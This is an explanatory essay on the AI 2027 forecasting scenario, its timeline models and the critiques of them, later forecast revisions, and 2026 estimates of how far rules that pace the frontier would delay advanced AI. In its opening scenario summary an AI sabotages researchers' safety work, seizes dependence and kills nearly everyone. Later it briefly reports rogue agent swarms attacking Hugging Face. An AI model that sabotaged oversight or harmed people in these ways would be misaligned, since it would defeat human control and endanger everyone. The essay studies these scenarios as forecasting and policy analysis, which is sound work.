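In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are unreliable assistants. By early 2026 they speed up OpenBrain's work on AI software by 50%. Early in 2027 they come close to writing all its code, and China steals the company's model. The AI then helps to improve itself, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task. Researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety work, an employee leaks a warning to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down.

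AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing to build more powerful AI. The AI builds successors that share its goals, governments come to depend on it for almost everything, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI and keeps control, although nobody can be sure the safer method has worked.

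Lifland explained the two endings in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. The team thought the race ending was more likely, but worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a slowdown that would succeed even if a few months were not enough to make the AI safe, but could not come up with one that seemed realistic.

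The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's judgement. When Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of AI matching top experts by 2027. By publication he had moved his estimate to 2028, but the team kept the story's dates because changing them would have taken a lot of work and 2027 still seemed one of the most likely years. Lifland built the models of timing late in the project, after the year had been chosen, and told AXRP that they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

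### How METR measures AI by the length of a task

The simpler of the two timing models starts from a measurement by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. To describe these systems' ability in units that anyone could understand, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts.

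METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *h* is one hour and *k* is 1, the AI completes half of the tasks that take a human one hour, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The human time measures how hard a task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

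Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate it would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Since 2024 it appeared to double every three and a half months, but that figure rested on few models. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, calls a straight trend line a great place to start a forecast.

METR has published long lists of its measure's limitations. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers. The human times come from people who know no more about the project than a new hire would. When METR applied the method to tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, it found horizons 40 to 100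 times shorter.

METR's time horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The intervals are widening because METR has too few tasks long enough for the newest models to fail, so small choices in the analysis now matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

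It is unclear exactly what a time horizon of years would mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take a person months involve working with other people. Forecasters who extend the trend that far have to guess what the horizon means as well as how long it will be.

### From a task length to a year

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, extended METR's trend anyway to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but thirty times faster. The company must also be able to run thirty copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. Nikola Jurkovic had also worked on METR's paper.

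Jurkovic and Lifland started from METR's estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 15 minutes. They assumed that this task length, or horizon, was doubling every 4.5 months, and each guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, with a plausible range from one month to 1,200 years.

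They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, a 10% chance to a slowdown and a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, *n* of these shrinking doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

This table applies both shapes to the central guesses, counting from March 2025:

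| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

The full model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release. In the model, progress also speeds up as AI begins to help with AI research. The program draws the uncertain numbers at random many times and collects the resulting dates.

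The second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also built. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would roughly match the best humans on these tasks. They then added the estimated time AI would need to gain each ability it still lacked, such as handling very large programs or working without a test to check its answers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates for this model.

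| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | RE-Bench model | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

Each entry is the year by which the forecaster gave an even chance of a superhuman coder existing. The dates in the last column allow for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch set out the disagreement separately in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, but his company's later date attracted far less attention than the 2027 in the scenario's title.

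### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) mainly criticises the bottom row of the first table. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting point and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

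A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts, but choosing it requires a reason. Lifland argued that as tasks get longer, extending them further takes fewer new skills. An AI that can do a hundred-year project already knows how to plan and correct its mistakes, so moving to a five-hundred-year project is a smaller step than going from one minute to five. He also argued that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point. titotal doubted the first argument because AI learns from examples, and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The second argument, even if right, doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

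The model put no uncertainty on the 10%, which was one of its most influential inputs. titotal then fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points. Each had three adjustable numbers and they fitted about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data to trust, and they put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. Climate scientists arguing over RCP8.5 had the same difficulty with their fifteen years of emissions data.

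The critique also found that the group had publicised a graph its model had not produced. It appeared beside the story and on social media, where Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points, which fitted the curve less well.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo and awarded titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model, and he withdrew an argument for acceleration based on the gap between companies' internal and public models. He also agreed that the write-up should have made it clearer that even the "exponential" case sped up once AI began to help with research, and that the team had set the RE-Bench dates partly by judgement. He did not accept that forecasters should leave out important factors because nobody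 has measured them, and he thought the model was still the best available. An updated version had already moved his medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030.

Lifland and Jurkovic admitted another error that December. Their program estimates how much AI speeds up research between now and the arrival of a superhuman coder. If the speed-up is 1.1 times today and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives, the intended formula gives 1.87 halfway. A bug made the program give 3.06, which made the median date about nine months earlier. titotal had noticed a symptom of the same bug when the program, run backwards, gave a speed for AI research in 2022 far below what Jurkovic believed it had been.

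Some admirers of titotal's critique also defended *AI 2027*. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praises titotal's work but finds its demand for a close match with past data too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but argues that a flawed model can still be useful. That argument is close to Hodges's position on bad models, and it is reasonable for people who know that the model is flawed. However, the December note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" came eight months after publication, when most of the scenario's readers had already read it.

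### The most likely year and the middle year

Much of the later quarrel about dates came from confusing a forecast's mode with its median. The mode is the most likely date, and the median is the date with equal chances on either side. They coincide in a symmetrical distribution. Forecasts of a new technology are usually lopsided, with the median later than the mode, because the technology can't arrive before today but might take decades.

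Here is an illustration with invented numbers, which are not the authors' own forecast. Suppose that the wait for some AI milestone, counted from April 2025, follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Let the median be 3.5 years and sigma, which sets the spread, be 0.75. The median date is October 2028. The mode is

3.5 × e^(−0.75²) ≈ 2.0 years

which falls in April 2027.

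| Year | Chance that the milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | 2% |
| 2026 | 16% |
| 2027 | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% |
| 2029 | 12% |
| 2030 | 9% |
| Later | 25% |

A forecaster with this distribution could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 63% chance that the milestone would come later. If she put 2027 in a title and afterwards mentioned that her median was late 2028, most readers would think she had changed her mind, even though she hadn't.

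### The dates move out and back

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts, but by less than the headlines suggested. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of those forecasts, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The medians below are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

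| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and gave his new date as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The group then released a new model, the AI Futures Model, and newspapers reported a postponement. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

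The history corrected three errors in such reports. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a date from the new model, which exaggerates the change, as the illustration shows. Several also presented the new model's default date as Kokotajlo's, although Lifland had chosen the settings. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, it added a note to the story's opening page explaining that 2027 was the modal year.

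In 2026 the group reversed direction and moved its dates earlier, first in April and then slightly further in a second update published after July. It estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. That is a good result for a scenario about the future, though the group chose the measures and did the assessment itself. The group also made clear in the second update that its dates now assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing them down, so in the terms used here the dates are projections.

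On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a United States Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He presented this as a personal guess and said that nobody knew when the companies would succeed. His estimate isn't directly comparable with the dates in the table, because automating AI research is an earlier milestone than AGI. A reporter who compared "2028" with "2030" would exaggerate the change, as the earlier articles did.

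He asked for much more openness from the companies, complaining that METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents in which groups of AI agents went rogue, and had only six days on the premises. He also asked the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example. Neither request depends much on the date, because his evidence came mostly from an attack that had already happened, by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

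### What the story changed in Washington

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. Soon after it came out, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo and then Vance, who told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." This is probably true, since Vance had nothing obvious to gain by saying it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

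By the test of influence set out earlier, this is weak evidence of any effect on a decision. Vance did not name a decision that the story had influenced, and he was worried about China before it appeared. President Trump had ordered an AI action plan in January 2025, ten weeks before *AI 2027* came out, and the plan was published that July, titled *Winning the Race*. Conceptual influence is more plausible, because the vice president publicly discussed whether his government could halt a technology that had escaped control, and he did not dismiss the idea. But *AI 2027* may also have strengthened the view it was meant to change, because a race with China drives most of its plot.

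The second piece of evidence comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry. Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House senior policy adviser, was angry when Kokotajlo's date moved and thought, in Marcus's words, that he had been "sold a bill of goods". An embarrassing admission like this is stronger evidence than a boast, but Krishnan identified nothing he had done because of the scenario. He also had a reason to complain, because a failed prediction is a convenient argument against people who want to restrict AI. President Trump used RCP8.5 in the same way. In both cases, the modellers had not quite made the forecast that supposedly failed.

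Marcus made the largest claim, writing that the United States had built its "entire national policy" on AI around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. He based this on the similarity between the story's talking points and Washington's, and on his impression that the White House takes its cues from podcasts whose hosts had embraced the story. But the main direction of policy was set before the story came out in April 2025. Officials could also have got their sense of urgency elsewhere, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years and had far more access to the government than Kokotajlo did. The administration also did little in 2025 that Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted. If the story had shaped policy as Marcus says, it would be hard to explain why officials adopted its urgency but not its warnings of danger.

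AI 2027 most clearly affected the standing of its own team. Within weeks almost a million people had visited the website, and the team was giving talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Seventeen months later its leader testified to senators. His time at OpenAI may have been enough to get him invited, but the scenario had made him much better known.

### A plan instead of a prediction

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. AI companies publish all their research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down.

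*AI 2027* said it was not a recommendation and aimed only at predictive accuracy. *Plan A* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and its authors do not expect governments to carry it out. They do predict what would follow if governments did, so the later chapters are a projection. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo argued that the group should recommend what it thinks best even to people who are "probably not going to listen".

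The new label removes an ambiguity that the climate pathways had. The lowest pathway relied on huge amounts of carbon removal, but nobody had said whether the modellers were predicting the removal, recommending it or only showing that the arithmetic worked. *Plan A* clearly recommends that politicians seek the deal. A politician still has to judge its projection, and she should remember that the people who want the plan adopted also wrote the scenario in which it succeeds.

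The authors defend the method as "scenario scrutiny". They think most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed, because the writer has to say who does what, in which year, and why nobody stops them. Their own experience supports this. When they could not write the slowdown ending in 2025, they learned that a pause of a few months was unlikely to be enough if making AI safe proved hard. They would probably have missed this problem if they had written their proposal as a list of principles. *Plan A*, with its long delay, is partly a response to it.

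### Plausible steps and improbable wholes

Adding detail to a story also makes it less likely to come true, yet more convincing. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break in relations could come about.

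Marcus made this objection when *AI 2027* came out, granting "some very small probability" that events would go exactly as described and a vastly higher one that they would not. He was right, but the same is true of every detailed story, including one in which AI falls short of expectations. Lifland agrees that the scenario's details are individually unlikely. He told AXRP that the team had given its specific account of the AI's goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, and that any other specific account would have been unlikely too.

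He also pointed out that a scenario built from the most likely event at every step would be calmer than the world usually turns out to be. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, such a scenario would never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thought in retrospect that the team should have included more surprises, although each one would have given critics something else to call absurd.

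The objection is serious when a reader finds the conclusion more believable because the story is vivid. The claim that matters to a government is that AI might automate its own development within a few years and that its makers might then lose control. That claim doesn't depend on the theft by China, the leaked memo or the biological weapon, so it could be much more probable than the whole story, though its probability could still be low. The story doesn't show how probable the claim is, and the timing models cover only the automation of AI development, not the loss of control.

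Concrete scenarios have the advantage that people can check them. Kokotajlo published an earlier one in August 2021, which correctly anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, but also predicted many things that did not happen. A vague warning would have been safer for him but less useful to others. Checking works best if someone other than the author does it, and if the probabilities of the main claims are written down beforehand.

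*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, similarly advises governments to use forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, and not to plan around a single date. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. On this view, a scenario needs to be plausible, serious and neglected to deserve officials' attention, and *AI 2027* met that standard whether its date was 2027 or 2030. Sarma and colleagues also want independent experts to test influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested. In 2025 a physicist did much of that testing for *AI 2027* in their spare time, two months after the scenario had spread worldwide.

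## Estimates of how far a rule would delay advanced AI, 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their critics argued over "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing work on the most advanced AI. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The next day the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published estimates of how much time such a rule would gain. Legislators can use these figures more directly than a predicted date for superintelligence, because they estimate the effect of a particular rule.

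### What pacing means

That summer more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make AI safer.

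Supporters of pacing didn't agree on what it involved. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what the word meant or how a government would enforce it. The think tank IFP wanted companies to move resources out of automated AI research only if that research crossed thresholds set in advance. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" for anything that delays AI reaching a given level of ability, and its estimates measure that delay.

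In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law, including risk assessments and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His fourth principle was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

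Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. According to *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it also put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

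### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the two timing models behind *AI 2027*. It simulates a leading AI company using the company's computing power, its number of human researchers, and the amount of research its AI can do. The modellers forecast the first two, and the simulation calculates the third as it runs.

The simulated company divides its compute in fixed shares between training new models, running experiments and running AI programmers. Human and AI programmers write the code for the experiments. Code and compute can replace each other only slightly, so even if the company had unlimited programmers, its compute would still limit its experiments. How much the company learns also depends on its "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Taste multiplied by the rate of experiments gives research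 effort, *R*.

Research effort improves the software. If *S* is software efficiency, roughly how much ability the company gets from each unit of compute, then

growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^β

where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Multiplying *S* by the compute used for training gives "effective compute", the model's main measure of how capable the AI is. As effective compute rises, the AI can do more of the coding and its taste improves. Research effort therefore rises, which raises *S* and effective compute again.

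Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on β and *m*, where each doubling of effective compute multiplies the AI's taste by 2^*m*. If only taste improves, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β − *m*) times as long as the one before. With β at 1 and *m* at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows. With *m* at 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates. In the version released in December 2025, on Lifland's settings, the loop accelerated through taste alone in 38% of simulations. In the median case it faded, though the company could still reach superintelligence more slowly as its compute grew.

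The model dates several milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Could replace all the company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Matches the best human's research taste, so it can fully automate AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | As far ahead of the best humans as twice the gap between them and the median professional |

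The group warns that its step from research ability to general ability is very rough, and that evidence supports only some of the parameters while the rest are "intuitive guesses". The length of the takeoff depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The modellers estimated that rate from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have also changed how they forecast when coding will be automated. They first extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody could say which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 keeps doubling, so if programmers are now 1.5 times as fast, successive doublings make them 2, 3 and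 then 5 times as fast.

Changes of this kind can matter more than new data. When the group replaced the *AI 2027* model, its central date for a superhuman coder became about five years later. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would help researchers less before it could do all the coding. The group attributed more of its change of mind to better modelling than to new evidence.

### From a rule to a delay

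The model's website has a policy explorer, where anyone can see AI's projected path under a chosen rule. To estimate the delay, the modeller runs the simulation without the rule, runs it again with the rule restricting one of the company's inputs, and calculates the difference between the dates on which the AI reaches a milestone. Repeating this with many draws of the uncertain parameters gives a range of delays, and the group quotes the median.

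Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model takes 120 days of research at today's speed, and that using it makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. Under a 60-day waiting period, researchers must continue with an older model for those 60 days.

| Model | Finished without the rule | Finished with a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | day 120 | day 120 | none |
| Second | day 200 | day 220 | 20 days |
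| Third | day 253 | day 293 | 40 days |
| Fourth | day 289 | day 347 | 58 days |
| Fifth | day 313 | day 384 | 72 days |

The second model is only 20 days late because the researchers keep working during the 60-day wait. In that time, they do work with the old model that would have taken 40 days with the new one. The delays add up, so a waiting period postpones later milestones more than earlier ones. If all research stopped during each wait, the fifth model would be 240 days late.

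The delay depends on how much each model speeds up research. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the fifth model would be 40 days late, and if AI gave researchers no help at all, the rule would cause no delay. A waiting period therefore causes the longest delay when AI is improving itself fastest. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly should expect the rule to cause little delay.

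*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave estimates of how far Amodei's proposals would delay advanced AI. Two weeks earlier, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) had given an estimate for a different rule, a cap on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research, meaning any work that makes its AI more capable.

| Rule | Conditions | Median or rough delay |
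|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Company keeps to it throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
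| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

Lifland called the conditions in the first row generous. Amodei's rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could keep using a series of small improvements and lose less time. The six-week delay has little effect because it holds up one training run while the research behind it continues. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this delay.

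Larsen and Dean call their figure rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. In their example, a company without a cap spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would leave it with about a quarter as much for that research. If a company with a tenth of the compute takes six times as long to get through the takeoff, then by the same scaling a company with a quarter takes about three times as long. A six-month takeoff would then last about nineteen months, a delay of roughly a year, while a two-year takeoff would last more than six years. The delay therefore depends on the takeoff's original length, which forecasters dispute.

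A cap on AI R&D compute slows progress at once, whereas a waiting period before deployment has little effect until AI is doing much of the research. Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged caps similar or slightly better and would ideally combine the two. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of where the compute for safety research comes from, finds that taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged and that only taking it from capabilities research delays them.

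All these figures assume that companies obey. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period needs audited records of compute, because otherwise a company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

### Two runs of one model

Gould and Bostock (2026) published a second set of estimates on the forum LessWrong on 2 December, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because the older model that researchers would use in the meantime is only slightly behind the new one.

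Lifland's estimate of 3.5 to 5 months and Gould and Bostock's estimate of four months both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock's result shows that outsiders can run the model and get a similar answer, which is useful, as it was when Stephen Eglen reproduced the Imperial College tables, but it adds no evidence that the assumptions are right. If the model overstates how much AI helps researchers, both estimates are too high. They also agree less closely than they appear to, because Lifland's five months is for AI that matches top experts and Gould and Bostock's four months is for superintelligence.

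A separate calculation can still differ for bad reasons. Olle Häggström assumed six more generations of models before Anthropic lost control, each with a 14-day wait, which gave a delay of 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37, because he assumed that nothing would progress during the waits. He made that assumption to be generous to Amodei, and said that six generations might be "a gross overestimate".

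Models with a different structure give more useful comparisons. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) rebuilt the AI Futures Project's simple model with one main change. He split research taste in two and assumed that AI would be slow to learn the part that is hard to supervise, which is judging whether a result that looks good on a test has real value. With no pacing, his model dates Top-Expert-Dominating AI to February 2029. When he let both kinds of taste improve at the original rate, the date was June 2027. This twenty-month difference from one assumption is several times larger than any delay estimated for a waiting period.

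*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses different equations and finds that if compute grows half as fast, METR's time horizon also grows half as fast. This supports the idea that limiting compute slows AI. But the calculation excludes the possibility that AI could keep improving itself through software alone, so it can't test the self-improvement loop that produces the waiting-period estimates.

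### What could check the figures

Nobody can observe the delay, because a government either adopts a rule or doesn't, but people can check the quantities the estimate depends on. The most important of these is how much AI already speeds up AI research.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the rate of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

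The group prominently reported that its model had been wrong and moved its forecasts for full automation of AI research into 2027, but could not establish the cause of the error. One of its new methods kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. Those simulations agree with the evidence because the group selected them for it, much as World3 agreed with later data after researchers had refitted it.

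METR's estimate may credit AI with too much of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Doubling both therefore doubles progress, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute 1.37. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In that case, a waiting period would achieve less than the model suggests, and a compute cap would look better by comparison.

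Tadepalli also argues, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Progress from there to AI that beats experts in every field might depend on data that companies can't collect quickly. The estimate of 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work relies on that further step, so it is less secure than the estimate of 2 months for AI research.

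The companies' records could provide another check. A lab whose progress hadn't sped up would lose little time under a waiting period, even if AI wrote most of its code, because AI can contribute a good deal to gains without making them arrive faster than before. Regular measurements of the lab's AI, checked by an outsider, would show whether progress was speeding up.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the task lengths forecast from METR's benchmark were 33 times those OpenAI had found and 41 times Google's. The gap supports METR's own warnings about its measure. It counts less against the current AI Futures Model, which has relied more on programmers' speed since August.

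Anthropic could provide a better check than any of these. During each 14-day wait, its researchers will use an older model although a newer one exists. If the company recorded how much work they completed before and after switching, it would learn how much the new model helps, which is only an assumption in the explorer. Two weeks is short, but a series of such measurements would be more informative than another run of the explorer.

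### Interests and decisions

The model's builders are also campaigners. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible so that the United States can negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume slowly if China refuses. His group estimates that a rival's proposals would delay advanced AI by days or months and that its own cap would delay it by a year, which suits its campaign. But the group also described waiting periods as promising, had proposed a nine-month version in August, and assumed favourable conditions for Amodei's rule. In a discussion of the original release, the AI Futures Project said that it considered itself mainly a research organisation and deliberately put less effort into publicity.

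Those who favour milder rules have interests too. Anthropic would have to obey a speed limit, and it competes with companies that might not. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei's announcement, Parekh reports, so investors evidently weren't alarmed by the cost. The same law would apply to Google, and the case for it would be weaker if Google found that its own progress had not sped up. By contrast, Häggström thinks companies should stop unilaterally, and he published his 84-day figure to show that Anthropic's offer was inadequate.

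By early December 2026 no government was known to have based a decision on any of these numbers. The estimates of what Anthropic's two measures would do came one and two days after Amodei announced the measures, so the measures can't have been based on those estimates. He may have taken the idea of a waiting period from the group's August proposal, but there is no public evidence that the modelling persuaded him.

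So far, people have used the figures to argue for stronger rules. Lifland cites the two months in asking for a longer wait, and Gould and Bostock compare their 126 days with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Their comparison would still support a stronger rule if the model underestimated the delay by a factor of three, since 378 days is only slightly more than a year.

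## Computing-power thresholds in AI law

Before the AI Futures Project published its estimates of delay, several governments had written a much simpler model into law. Under it, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train an AI model determines whether the company has extra legal duties. California sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and the European Union at 10^25. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

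### Operations, ability and risk

To train a language model, chips adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Each multiplication or addition along the way is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers estimate the total with

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

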